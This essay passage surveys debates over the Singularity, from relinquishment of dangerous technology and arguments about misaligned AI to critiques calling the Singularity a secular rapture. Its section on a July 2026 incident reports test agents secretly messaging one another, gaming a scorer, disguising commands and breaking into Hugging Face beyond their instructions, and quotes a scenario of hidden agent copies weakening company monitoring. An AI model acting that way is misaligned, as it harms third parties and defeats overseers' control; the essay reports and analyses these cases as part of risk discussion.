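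He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs but continue working in the field. Nanotechnologists, for example, could agree not to build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. They could also use what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A replicator of this type has to receive the instructions for making another one from a secure central server instead of carrying them itself, so the copying stops when the operators turn the server off.

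Kurzweil relied on regulation, surveillance and defensive technology to handle the remaining dangers. His test case was the computer virus, which also replicates itself and which people had feared would destroy the networks it spread through. He said defenders had kept the damage to less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers and networks, and that people would respond much more vigorously to something lethal.

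The comparison leaves out that the defenders learned by studying thousands of attacks, each of which the network survived. A sufficiently lethal plague might not leave time for a second attempt. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, yet millions of people died before the world could test, make and distribute enough of it.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, replied more angrily. His Extropy Institute essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) calls relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". Six billion people would never agree to it, he wrote, and if only the responsible ones stopped, they would disarm themselves. He argued that open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences. More also thought that Joy had ignored the harm of waiting, since ageing and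 disease already cause what he called a "serial extinction" of human beings, one at a time.

About 60 million people die each year. If the new technologies would prevent all of these deaths, an assumption generous to More, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths, about 7% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than seven percentage points, and a much smaller reduction would be enough if future generations also count. But More also wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival. He valued the growth of knowledge and human powers above mere survival, so no estimate of the risk can settle the disagreement.

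### From replicators to misaligned AI

More remarked in passing that runaway AI had attracted less attention than nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with every advance. Over the next two decades, runaway AI came to attract more. Nobody built assemblers, and in 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that nanotechnology could manufacture things without free-living replicators. Meanwhile, AI improved quickly through methods that left even its developers unsure how it worked.

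The main worry became misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Yudkowsky had worked on this since the early 2000s and grew steadily more pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for his institute, "death with dignity", on April Fools' Day 2022. He was only ostensibly joking when he said that humanity would not solve the alignment problem.

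Unlike a replicator, a capable misaligned AI could change its plan when it met an obstacle. Grey goo copies a fixed design, so a defence that works against one particle works against all of them. Merkle's server would stop a nanobot by withholding its instructions, because the nanobot cannot look for them elsewhere, but an AI system might find another source. The danger from AI also does not require a terrorist or a careless laboratory, since developers with good intentions could cause it.

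### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the fullest popular case for this fear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The core of their argument goes like this:

1. Developers do not write an AI model's goals. They train it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well.
2. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so nobody can predict which of them a model will end up with. Evolution, similarly, favoured humans who left descendants, but once people were clever enough they invented contraception.
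3. Very few of these goals would leave room for people if a superintelligence pursued them to the full. It would kill everyone as a side effect of putting the Earth to other uses.
4. Engineers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. Their methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

*IABIED Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The forecast is conditional on someone building the machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent.

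Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give one of the best replies in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their arguments do not depend on it. They object that evolution is a poor model for AI training. Evolution can alter only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the neural network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

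This weakens step 2, though upbringing works partly because children inherit the same human nature as their parents or others who raise them. A language model doesn't inherit human nature, but it does learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and it is unclear how far this makes its goals human.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the single try in step 4. They argue that a long range separates a powerless system from an unstoppable one. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. AI systems will pass through that range, and developers can correct the faults that appear. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. The method should keep working as long as developers notice the faults in time and the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger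 ones.

Barnett and colleagues' most general complaint is that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. When a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its developers trained it to seem so. Barnett and colleagues say that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite cases of models behaving badly, including a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", but their critics consider these failings human rather than alien. One reader replied that this was not reassuring, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims would be dangerous too.

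A more cautious argument supports a similar policy without near-certainty of ruin. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that nobody can be more than 90% confident in everything that has to go right, which leaves a double-digit chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. Someone who is 97% sure of each of four independent assumptions should be only about 89% sure of all four. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He is right, and the same arithmetic counts against the book, whose conclusion also depends on several uncertain steps. But a 10% chance of killing everyone would still be an excellent reason to stop the race.

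### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides of this dispute can cite an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right text for any task without doing the task. They wrongly believed that an automated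 scorer would also check their method, and hundreds of them began looking for ways to trick it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents that joined in were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent disguised its commands.

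Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, but they pursued a passing score instead, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Yet the goal was not very alien, since students also cheat in exams and help their friends cheat. Barnett and colleagues had named this kind of cheating as one of the more plausible risks of AI. The agents disguised their commands, seemingly to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI was also able to withdraw the main model afterwards, the sort of correction Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

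But the correction came late. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they kept breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July. If hundreds of copies of an agent will commit crimes for a test score, an agent doesn't need an alien goal to do harm. The incident therefore weakens the view that human-like motives make AI safe, but gives little support to the view that AI systems already want to get rid of people.

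It is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and impossible tasks encourage cheating. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic had reported similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

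Wijk and colleagues are more reliable on what the agents did than on why. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and agreed a list of seven questions with them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Because the transcripts were long, they relied on an OpenAI model to read most of them, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. Several readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version on LessWrong, complained about these terms, and one said nobody should call the report independent.

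Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, personally drew a much more alarming conclusion. Six months earlier, the cheating that researchers knew of had mostly involved single agents altering a test. Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with that, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group might recruit later models, weaken the company's monitoring and end up in control of its research. One reader doubted that most ways to seize power would be available so soon, and another thought the agents were simply trying very hard to complete a task. That may be true, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear exactly that kind of effort when it is directed at the wrong task.

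### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months after the break-in, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he gave up his shares to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's concession is better evidence than a rival's criticism would be, because he gained nothing obvious by saying this about his own employer.

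Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, by contrast joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that same month. In a statement quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

On 9 November he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody, not even an American president, could stop them. He thought many people would probably die. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as saying that the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months, because the events of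 the previous few months looked to him like the signs that would come shortly before a disaster.

Christiano has given other figures for shorter periods. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance that one will take over next year. If both figures cover the same year, they imply that such a system, once built, would have about a 30% chance of taking over.

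These numbers are Christiano's expert judgements, not calculations from a record of similar cases, because no such cases exist. Events will test them only weakly. If three years of rapid development pass without a takeover, a sceptic who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, while Christiano gave it 50%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by only about two to one. If governments slow development, as Christiano hopes, even that test will not apply.

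Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. His proposal is much closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's, because the companies would pause one line of research and could keep using their existing models. He does not think any current approach to alignment has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

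## The charge that the Singularity is a secular rapture

Joy, Yudkowsky and Christiano treat the Singularity as a forecast that may well come true. Other critics regard it as a religious story in technical language, and often call it "the rapture of the nerds". In some evangelical Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when Jesus takes believers up from the earth before the end. The comparison started as a joke among people who were themselves interested in a Singularity. Critics have since developed it into several arguments. Some say the idea descends from Christianity, some that people believe it because they long to escape death, and some that it offers a false hope in place of God.

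### A joke among enthusiasts

In December 1996, members of an email list for Extropians, the first organised transhumanists, argued about how seriously to take the Singularity. Anders Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship" on the list and saw no more reason to call a Singularity inevitable than to call the dictatorship of the proletariat inevitable. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship*, and wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), who was 17, replied the same day that his views came from his experience of people much cleverer or less clever than himself, not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse", but he could see why they looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others. Later that month Hara Ra (1996), another member, replaced "Powers", Yudkowsky's word for superhuman minds, with "God" and remarked that the discussion then became theology.

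The wording appears two years later in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. Shalizi's review *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999) quoted it as "the Rapture for nerds". The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that Extropians were jokingly calling the Singularity "the technorapture". In *Science fiction and politics*, a 2007 interview with Velcro City Tourist Board, MacLeod said that an Extropian had coined "rapture of the nerds" in a self-satirical article, which he did not name, and that his own version was a riff on it. The novel is therefore the earliest dated use of the wording that is easy to find, although the comparison appears earlier in the emails.

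People who quote MacLeod's line often leave out what happens in the book. *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005) points out that the nerds turn out to be right, because their uploaded minds are conscious. MacLeod had no objection to the Singularity in principle. He suspected that human-level AI was much harder than people supposed, since they had been predicting it within twenty years for as long as he could remember. He also suspected that the idea owed its popularity to millenarianism. He thought that it had flourished, like some other illusions, between the fall of the Berlin Wall and the fall of the Twin Towers, and that its moment had passed. He was wrong about its popularity, at least, since the heads of AI companies now use the word to describe the present.

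The phrase "the rapture of the geeks" reached engineers in June 2008 through *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette's introduction to a special issue of IEEE Spectrum. Zorpette complained that believers predicted fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, so he would need an unusually long life to benefit. Zorpette was mocking the hope of immortality rather than AI. Three of the scientists he had invited to write, Christof Koch, Giulio Tononi and Rodney Brooks, were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but less hopeful about uploading, especially in time for anyone now alive.

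Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of their 2012 comic novel. Its hero, who dislikes technology, sits on a jury that decides which inventions to release. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of the book, Doctorow described the novel's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt". Stross thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went to AI heaven tomorrow, and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". The two novelists made the phrase famous, but they were gentler than many of the critics who have borrowed it.

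### Does the idea descend from Christianity?

The historian David Noble made the broadest case for a link to Christianity in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), arguing that Western technology and Christianity have been entwined for more than a thousand years. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena held that the "mechanical arts" were part of humanity's original likeness to God, so people who practised them could recover some of what Adam had lost. Later thinkers, including Francis Bacon, made it a goal of science to recover Adam's power over nature. Noble traced this hope through nuclear weapons, spaceflight and genetic engineering to AI, where he found researchers who wanted to free the mind from the body.

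Noble showed that many inventors and scientists were devout, but so were most Europeans for most of that period. To show that religion shaped their work, he needed cases in which they would have done something else without it. Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, is a good example. He was a devout Orthodox Christian who thought that people had a duty to use science to resurrect all their ancestors, and would have to settle space to make room for them. His ideas influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and helped start Russian Cosmism, from which Goertzel's modern Cosmism takes its name.

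Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more precise comparison with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. He coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books that promise people immortality in machines. His main examples are Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Geraci defined apocalyptic belief by four features, and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) he matched them to passages in these books:

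1. A divided world. The ancient writers divided it between good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body and regard the body as a drag on the mind.
2. Alienation. The ancient writers asked why good people suffered. Moravec laments that people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, and calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death.
3. A transcendent new world. God was about to establish a kingdom without evil. Moravec and Kurzweil expect intelligence to spread across the universe and turn it into one enormous thinking computer.
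4. Purified bodies. Sinful human bodies could not enter God's kingdom, so believers would receive glorified ones. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds into robots, and later to live in virtual bodies.

Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to simulate dead people so accurately that the copies will be as good as the originals. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) also find a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the earth. Moravec expects robots to create a paradise for people before machines replace biological life.

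The second and third features match only loosely, because anyone who campaigns for change, even for cleaner water, is unhappy with the present and hopes for something better. The contempt for the body and the promise of a new one are more distinctive, but not everyone who expects superhuman machines shares them. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes neither uploading nor immortality, so the four features describe Moravec much better than they describe Good.

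Geraci says that these beliefs not only resemble Judaeo-Christian ones but result from them. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where people drew different ideas about robots from religion. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured things. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Neither Shinto nor Buddhism requires people to leave their bodies behind, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese have welcomed robots into ordinary life.

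Japan is only one country, and its writers have also imagined escaping the body. The heroine of *Ghost in the Shell*, a manga that began in 1989, merges with a program that has come to life on the network. The wish to live forever is also older than Judaism and Christianity, since the hero of the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh* searches for eternal life. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, accepts this wider religious ancestry. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes), he traces transhumanism to ancient hopes found in many cultures, which people expressed only through religion and magic until the Enlightenment. If Hughes is right, the idea that a single great event will bring a new world may come from Christianity, but the wish behind that idea comes from many cultures.

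Geraci wants people to recognise the forecast's promises as religious when they discuss them, but he does not use this history to refute the forecast. He writes that the promises influence public debate and research funding "whether or not they are plausible". Kurzweil's description of his own work as a "spiritual quest" gives Geraci some support. Another contributor to the 2019 symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali, accused Geraci of leaving out race and colonialism.

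### Horgan and Gray on why people believe it

According to the debunking version of the charge, people believe in the Singularity because they long for immortality, rather than because of the evidence. John Horgan, an American science journalist, made this argument in *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), his article for the same special issue as Zorpette's. He began by saying that, at 54, with grey hair and a bad knee, he would love to believe the Singularity was near.

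Most of the article is about neuroscience. Uploading a mind would require knowing the neural code, the rules by which the brain's electrical activity produces perceptions, memories and decisions. Neuroscientists had not worked it out. Even if they did, they might not be able to read an individual mind, because each brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience, as the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman stressed. According to *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, a summary by the transhumanist think tank IEET, these difficulties led Horgan to conclude that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

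The difficulties Horgan raised show that uploading was far off, but not that its advocates were religious. Engineers have made over-optimistic forecasts about nuclear fusion for decades without anyone suspecting them of religious faith. Horgan therefore also needed a motive, and he pointed to a yearning for transcendence, which he called understandable given how many serious problems people face. His objection to uploading is still a good one, but it has much less force against the rest of the forecast, because AI companies didn't need to know the neural code to build systems that prove famous theorems.

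Horgan was ruder two years later in *Singularity Schtick*, published in Scientific American, where he called the movement a "cult" and its annual conference "a revival meeting for the faithful". The New York Times had implied that people should take the Singularity seriously because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He was right that cleverness alone is not evidence, but a chip designer's opinion about the future of chips deserves more weight than the same person's opinion about reincarnation, because it draws on relevant knowledge.

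Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's claim that the brain is manageably simple. Kurzweil had argued that the design of the brain must be in the genome, which fits into about 50 million bytes when compressed. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept discovering deeper levels of complexity. Kurzweil's figure is also misleading because the genome helps build a newborn's brain but does not contain what a person later learns, which an upload would have to include.

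At the end of the piece, Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed in the Singularity or was only using it to sell books, lectures and health supplements. The second possibility fits badly with the religious explanation, because if Kurzweil no longer believed in the Singularity, he would not be looking to it for transcendence, though his customers might be.

The British philosopher John Gray places the Singularity in a much longer history. In *Black Mass* (2007) he argued that the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Nazis all inherited a Christian myth in which history ends with a final struggle and a perfected world. Many of them thought they had left religion behind, so they didn't recognise the myth. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), about attempts to use science to escape death, Gray treats Kurzweil as a successor to the eminent Victorians who went to seances to collect evidence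 of an afterlife and the Bolsheviks who expected science to abolish death. One of these Bolsheviks, the engineer Leonid Krasin, predicted that scientists would one day bring great men back to life, and later helped to organise the preservation of Lenin's body.

Krasin was a competent engineer and an atheist, which shows that neither protects a person from this kind of hope. But if Gray's category is wide enough to include Robespierre, Hitler and Kurzweil, we learn little about any of them by placing them in it. The political movements also asked their followers to destroy enemies, whereas Kurzweil asks his readers to look after their health and wait. Separately, Horgan and Gray mostly take for granted that a religious motive or pattern counts against a forecast at all.

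### Kurzweil compared with Hal Lindsey

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) of Pittsburgh Theological Seminary compared Kurzweil with a modern believer in the rapture, Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) was one of the most popular religious books of its time. Lindsey started from a saying of Jesus that "this generation" would not pass away before the end. He took this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, allowed about 40 years for a generation, and so expected the end by about 1988.

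In Lindsey's account, Jesus would first take up all true believers and give them new bodies. Seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist would follow, peaceful at first and then terrible. Christ would then return, rule for a thousand years, put down a last rebellion and judge the rebels. Finally, he would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them into a new heaven and earth.

Kurzweil's future also comes in stages. Technology speeds up and people begin to upload their minds. After the Singularity, superhuman intelligence turns the matter around it into computers, then fills the universe and perhaps moves on to other universes. Kurzweil also mentions the futurist John Smart's idea of "transcension", in which an advanced civilisation makes a new universe and leaves this one. Cole-Turner says that this brings Lindsey's rapture to mind. He finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both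 expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Like Lindsey, Kurzweil allowed 40 years, from his book in 2005 to the Singularity in 2045.

Cole-Turner considers the human role the main difference between Lindsey's account and Kurzweil's. Lindsey thought that technology only made human wickedness more destructive and that people could do almost nothing to affect the outcome. In Kurzweil's account, people bring about the change by inventing things. Cole-Turner warns against exaggerating this difference, because after the Singularity Kurzweil's superhuman intelligence takes over and people matter much less. Another difference is that Lindsey's God exists from the beginning, while Kurzweil's god-like intelligence appears only near the end.

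The table uses Lindsey's version of the rapture and Kurzweil's version of the Singularity because these match most closely. Kaczynski's list of parallels for "Technianity" was shorter and did not include the failures.

| Element | Rapture | Singularity | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Within about 40 years of 1948 | 2045 | Kurzweil extends measurable trends, while Lindsey interpreted scripture |
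| The elect | Everyone who believes in Christ | People who merge with machines | Belief makes no difference, and Kurzweil expects nearly everyone to benefit |
| New body | A glorified body that does not age or feel pain | An enhanced, robotic or virtual body | Engineers would have to build it, and Good's version has no new bodies |
| End of death | Eternal life, and the dead rise | Life without a fixed limit, and simulations of the dead | Accidents could still destroy an upload, and a simulation may be only a copy |
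| Judgement | Christ judges the living and the dead | None | Nobody separates the good from the wicked |
| Power behind it | God | Intelligence that people create | No god starts the process, and people could decide not to |

The most important difference is that Kurzweil uses trends. Anyone can look up how much computation a dollar buys this year and compare it with his curve. Lindsey's evidence was news stories that he matched with Bible verses, and it is hard to say what news before 1988 would have proved him wrong. But the measured trend covers only part of Kurzweil's forecast, which also includes mind uploading. Nobody has uploaded a mind, so there is no similar curve showing steady progress toward it.

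Critics who say that the Singularity has an elect usually mean the rich. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the Elite Geeks Version of the Rapture* says that "only a few will get there" and repeats the journalist Andrew Orlowski's description of "rich people building a lifeboat". This is an ordinary complaint about inequality and could turn out to be right, but it weakens the parallel with the rapture because Lindsey's believers did not have to pay.

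Cole-Turner's other comparisons also complicate the "secular rapture" label. He calls Vinge, who allows that superhuman minds may be hostile, the most obvious secular counterpart to Lindsey, though he finds science fiction about warring superhuman civilisations an even closer match. Kurzweil's confidence that intelligence will turn out well reminds him more of Rob Bell, a much gentler evangelical who wrote *Love Wins* and questioned whether God would send billions of people to hell.

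Cole-Turner also describes how Christians responded when the expected dates passed. The first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades, and later generations revised their beliefs about the future and the dead. Rick Warren, whose *The Purpose Driven Life* sold more than 30 million copies, told his readers it was futile to speculate about when Christ would return. Cole-Turner leaves open whether people who expect the Singularity will have to make a similar adjustment.

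### Christian objections to a rival hope

Some Christians point out the resemblance because they think the Singularity competes with their own faith. Wesley J. Smith, an American writer on bioethics, did so in *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things. He wrote it on the eve of 21 May 2011, the day followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping expected the rapture. His parallels include a specific moment, immortal bodies and the end of suffering. A more unusual one is that some Christians expect the lion to lie down with the lamb, while some transhumanists want to "uplift" animals into moral agents, which might also stop them from eating one another.

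Smith also argued that both beliefs rest on faith, which the biblical Letter to the Hebrews defines as "the evidence of things not seen". On that definition, anyone who expects an eclipse next year has faith too, so it doesn't distinguish religious predictions from scientific ones. He concluded only that transhumanists should not laugh at Camping's followers, because they were open to the same ridicule. He could hardly have concluded that resembling the rapture makes a belief false, since that would also count against the rapture itself, which many Christians believe in.

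The theologians mainly disagree with Singularity advocates about what people should hope for. Warren wrote that God wants people to become godly in character and that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation. Geraci and Robinson mention Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist who finds the promises of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christians hope for. Christians traditionally believe that God will raise the whole person, body included, whereas an upload leaves the body behind. A Christian can also object that an uploaded person would still be selfish or cruel, and would have more time to act that way.

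Church leaders have made similar points recently. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI, which warned against putting something people have made in God's place. It suggested that AI might be more seductive than the idols of the Bible because those could not speak. Pope Leo XIV, who took office that May, has generally been friendly to technology. He said in November 2025 that technological innovation can be a form of participation in God's act of creation, an idea that Noble's medieval theologians would have recognised. Two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in May 2025 to say they wanted AI that helps to cure diseases, but not autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control.

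Moore and Rodriguez's fear is much the same as Hinton's and does not depend on theology. The charge of idolatry is an objection about values, and it would stand even if all of Kurzweil's predictions came true, because a Christian could live for a thousand years and still need salvation. The charge can persuade only people who already think there is something better to hope for. An atheist may reply that living for a thousand years is worth more than the promise of an eternal life that does not exist.

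### What researchers found among believers

Geraci and the anthropologist Beth Singler have studied the people involved as well as their books. For *Apocalyptic AI*, his 2010 book, Geraci interviewed researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. He found that Moravec's vision had little to do with most researchers' daily work. He found more sympathy for it in Second Life, an online world whose residents already spent much of their time in virtual bodies they had designed. This finding counts against the idea that a hidden faith drove robotics as a whole. It may describe today's AI companies less well, since several of their leaders and researchers openly expect superhuman machines within years.

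Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people concerned with superintelligence, both online and at their meetings. Her main conclusion, as Geraci and Robinson summarise it, is that anxiety lies behind the hope as well as the fear. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. Singler compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The basilisk includes a judgement, which Kurzweil's forecast lacks. Few people on the forum seem to have accepted the argument, but some readers said that it frightened them badly.

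In an interview with Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler said that people who talk about AI "prophets" and "salvation" often laugh at religion. She thinks this is because they see themselves as rational and associate religion with prayers, icons and other physical acts that embarrass them. She does not mean the comparison with religion as an insult. In her view, people who refuse to call any of this religious miss a chance to understand themselves and ignore what believers have learned from discussing the same questions for thousands of years. She has also looked at people who believe they have met new gods through AI. They report new revelations, but the gods follow familiar patterns, as one would expect from models that learned from existing religious texts. The models can rearrange those texts into something that looks new to a person who hasn't read the originals.

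Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of what some believers say and feel, but it can't show how common those feelings are. The people who attend transhumanist meetings or post about their nightmares are not typical of everyone who expects superhuman AI.

### The charge against people who predict doom

For years critics used the phrase "secular rapture" mainly against optimists like Kurzweil, because the rapture is a happy event for those it takes. In 2026 several writers applied it to people who expect AI to kill everyone. Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, argues that prophets of destruction also promise salvation, and that their fear of technology conceals a faith in it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the fear of AI with the long list of dates on which people have expected the world to end. All of those dates passed safely, but no such list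 could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

Gilman wrote his essay in the week that Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He borrows an idea from Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher who studied communism and fascism. Voegelin thought these movements tried to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring history's final judgement into the present world by human effort. Gilman says the same of Silicon Valley, whether it expects abundance or extinction. In his account, a small group of initiates believes it is supervising a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgement, and this belief flatters the group's leaders by making them prophets.

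That is a fair description of how some AI companies talk about themselves. Hubinger, who defended Coxon, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, put the chance this decade at more than 10%, and continued to work at Anthropic. Yudkowsky fits the description much less well, because he wants governments to stop the process. If somebody builds the machine, he expects to die with everyone else, whereas Lindsey expected to be safely out of the way before the worst began. Johnson's point about salvation applies to Yudkowsky only in part. He hopes that people will eventually create a friendly superintelligence, but he does not expect those who believe his warning to be spared.

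Kevin Kelly told Gilman that there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". He complained that people say AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. Kelly is himself a Christian, having converted after an experience in Jerusalem one Easter morning. He thinks he would be bored in a heaven on earth. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with each improvement creating new problems.

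He also argues that people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. He counts language as one, and nobody learning to speak predicted that it would reorganise society. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before the rise, so the Singularity will always seem imminent. This argument works well against Altman's smooth curve but less well against Good. Language probably developed over many thousands of years, but people would notice if machines redesigned themselves within a few months. Some forecasts also do lie between heaven and extinction. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe a future in which people are comfortable but have no say in how society is run.

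Christians can turn the comparison against the pessimists in a different way. Peter Thiel, an investor who describes himself as a Christian, gave early funding to Yudkowsky's institute and once offered a "Singularity or bust" view of the future. In autumn 2025 he gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. According to press reports based on recordings, he suggested that in this century the Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel thus accuses people who warn of the end of bringing it closer, an accusation Yudkowsky makes against people who build AI.

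## Objections to the curves behind the forecast

The main difference between Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey is that Kurzweil extrapolates trends anyone can measure. Critics can therefore attack his forecast by showing that the trends will not last. The most persistent of these critics is Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster in Switzerland who collected some of the data Kurzweil used.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

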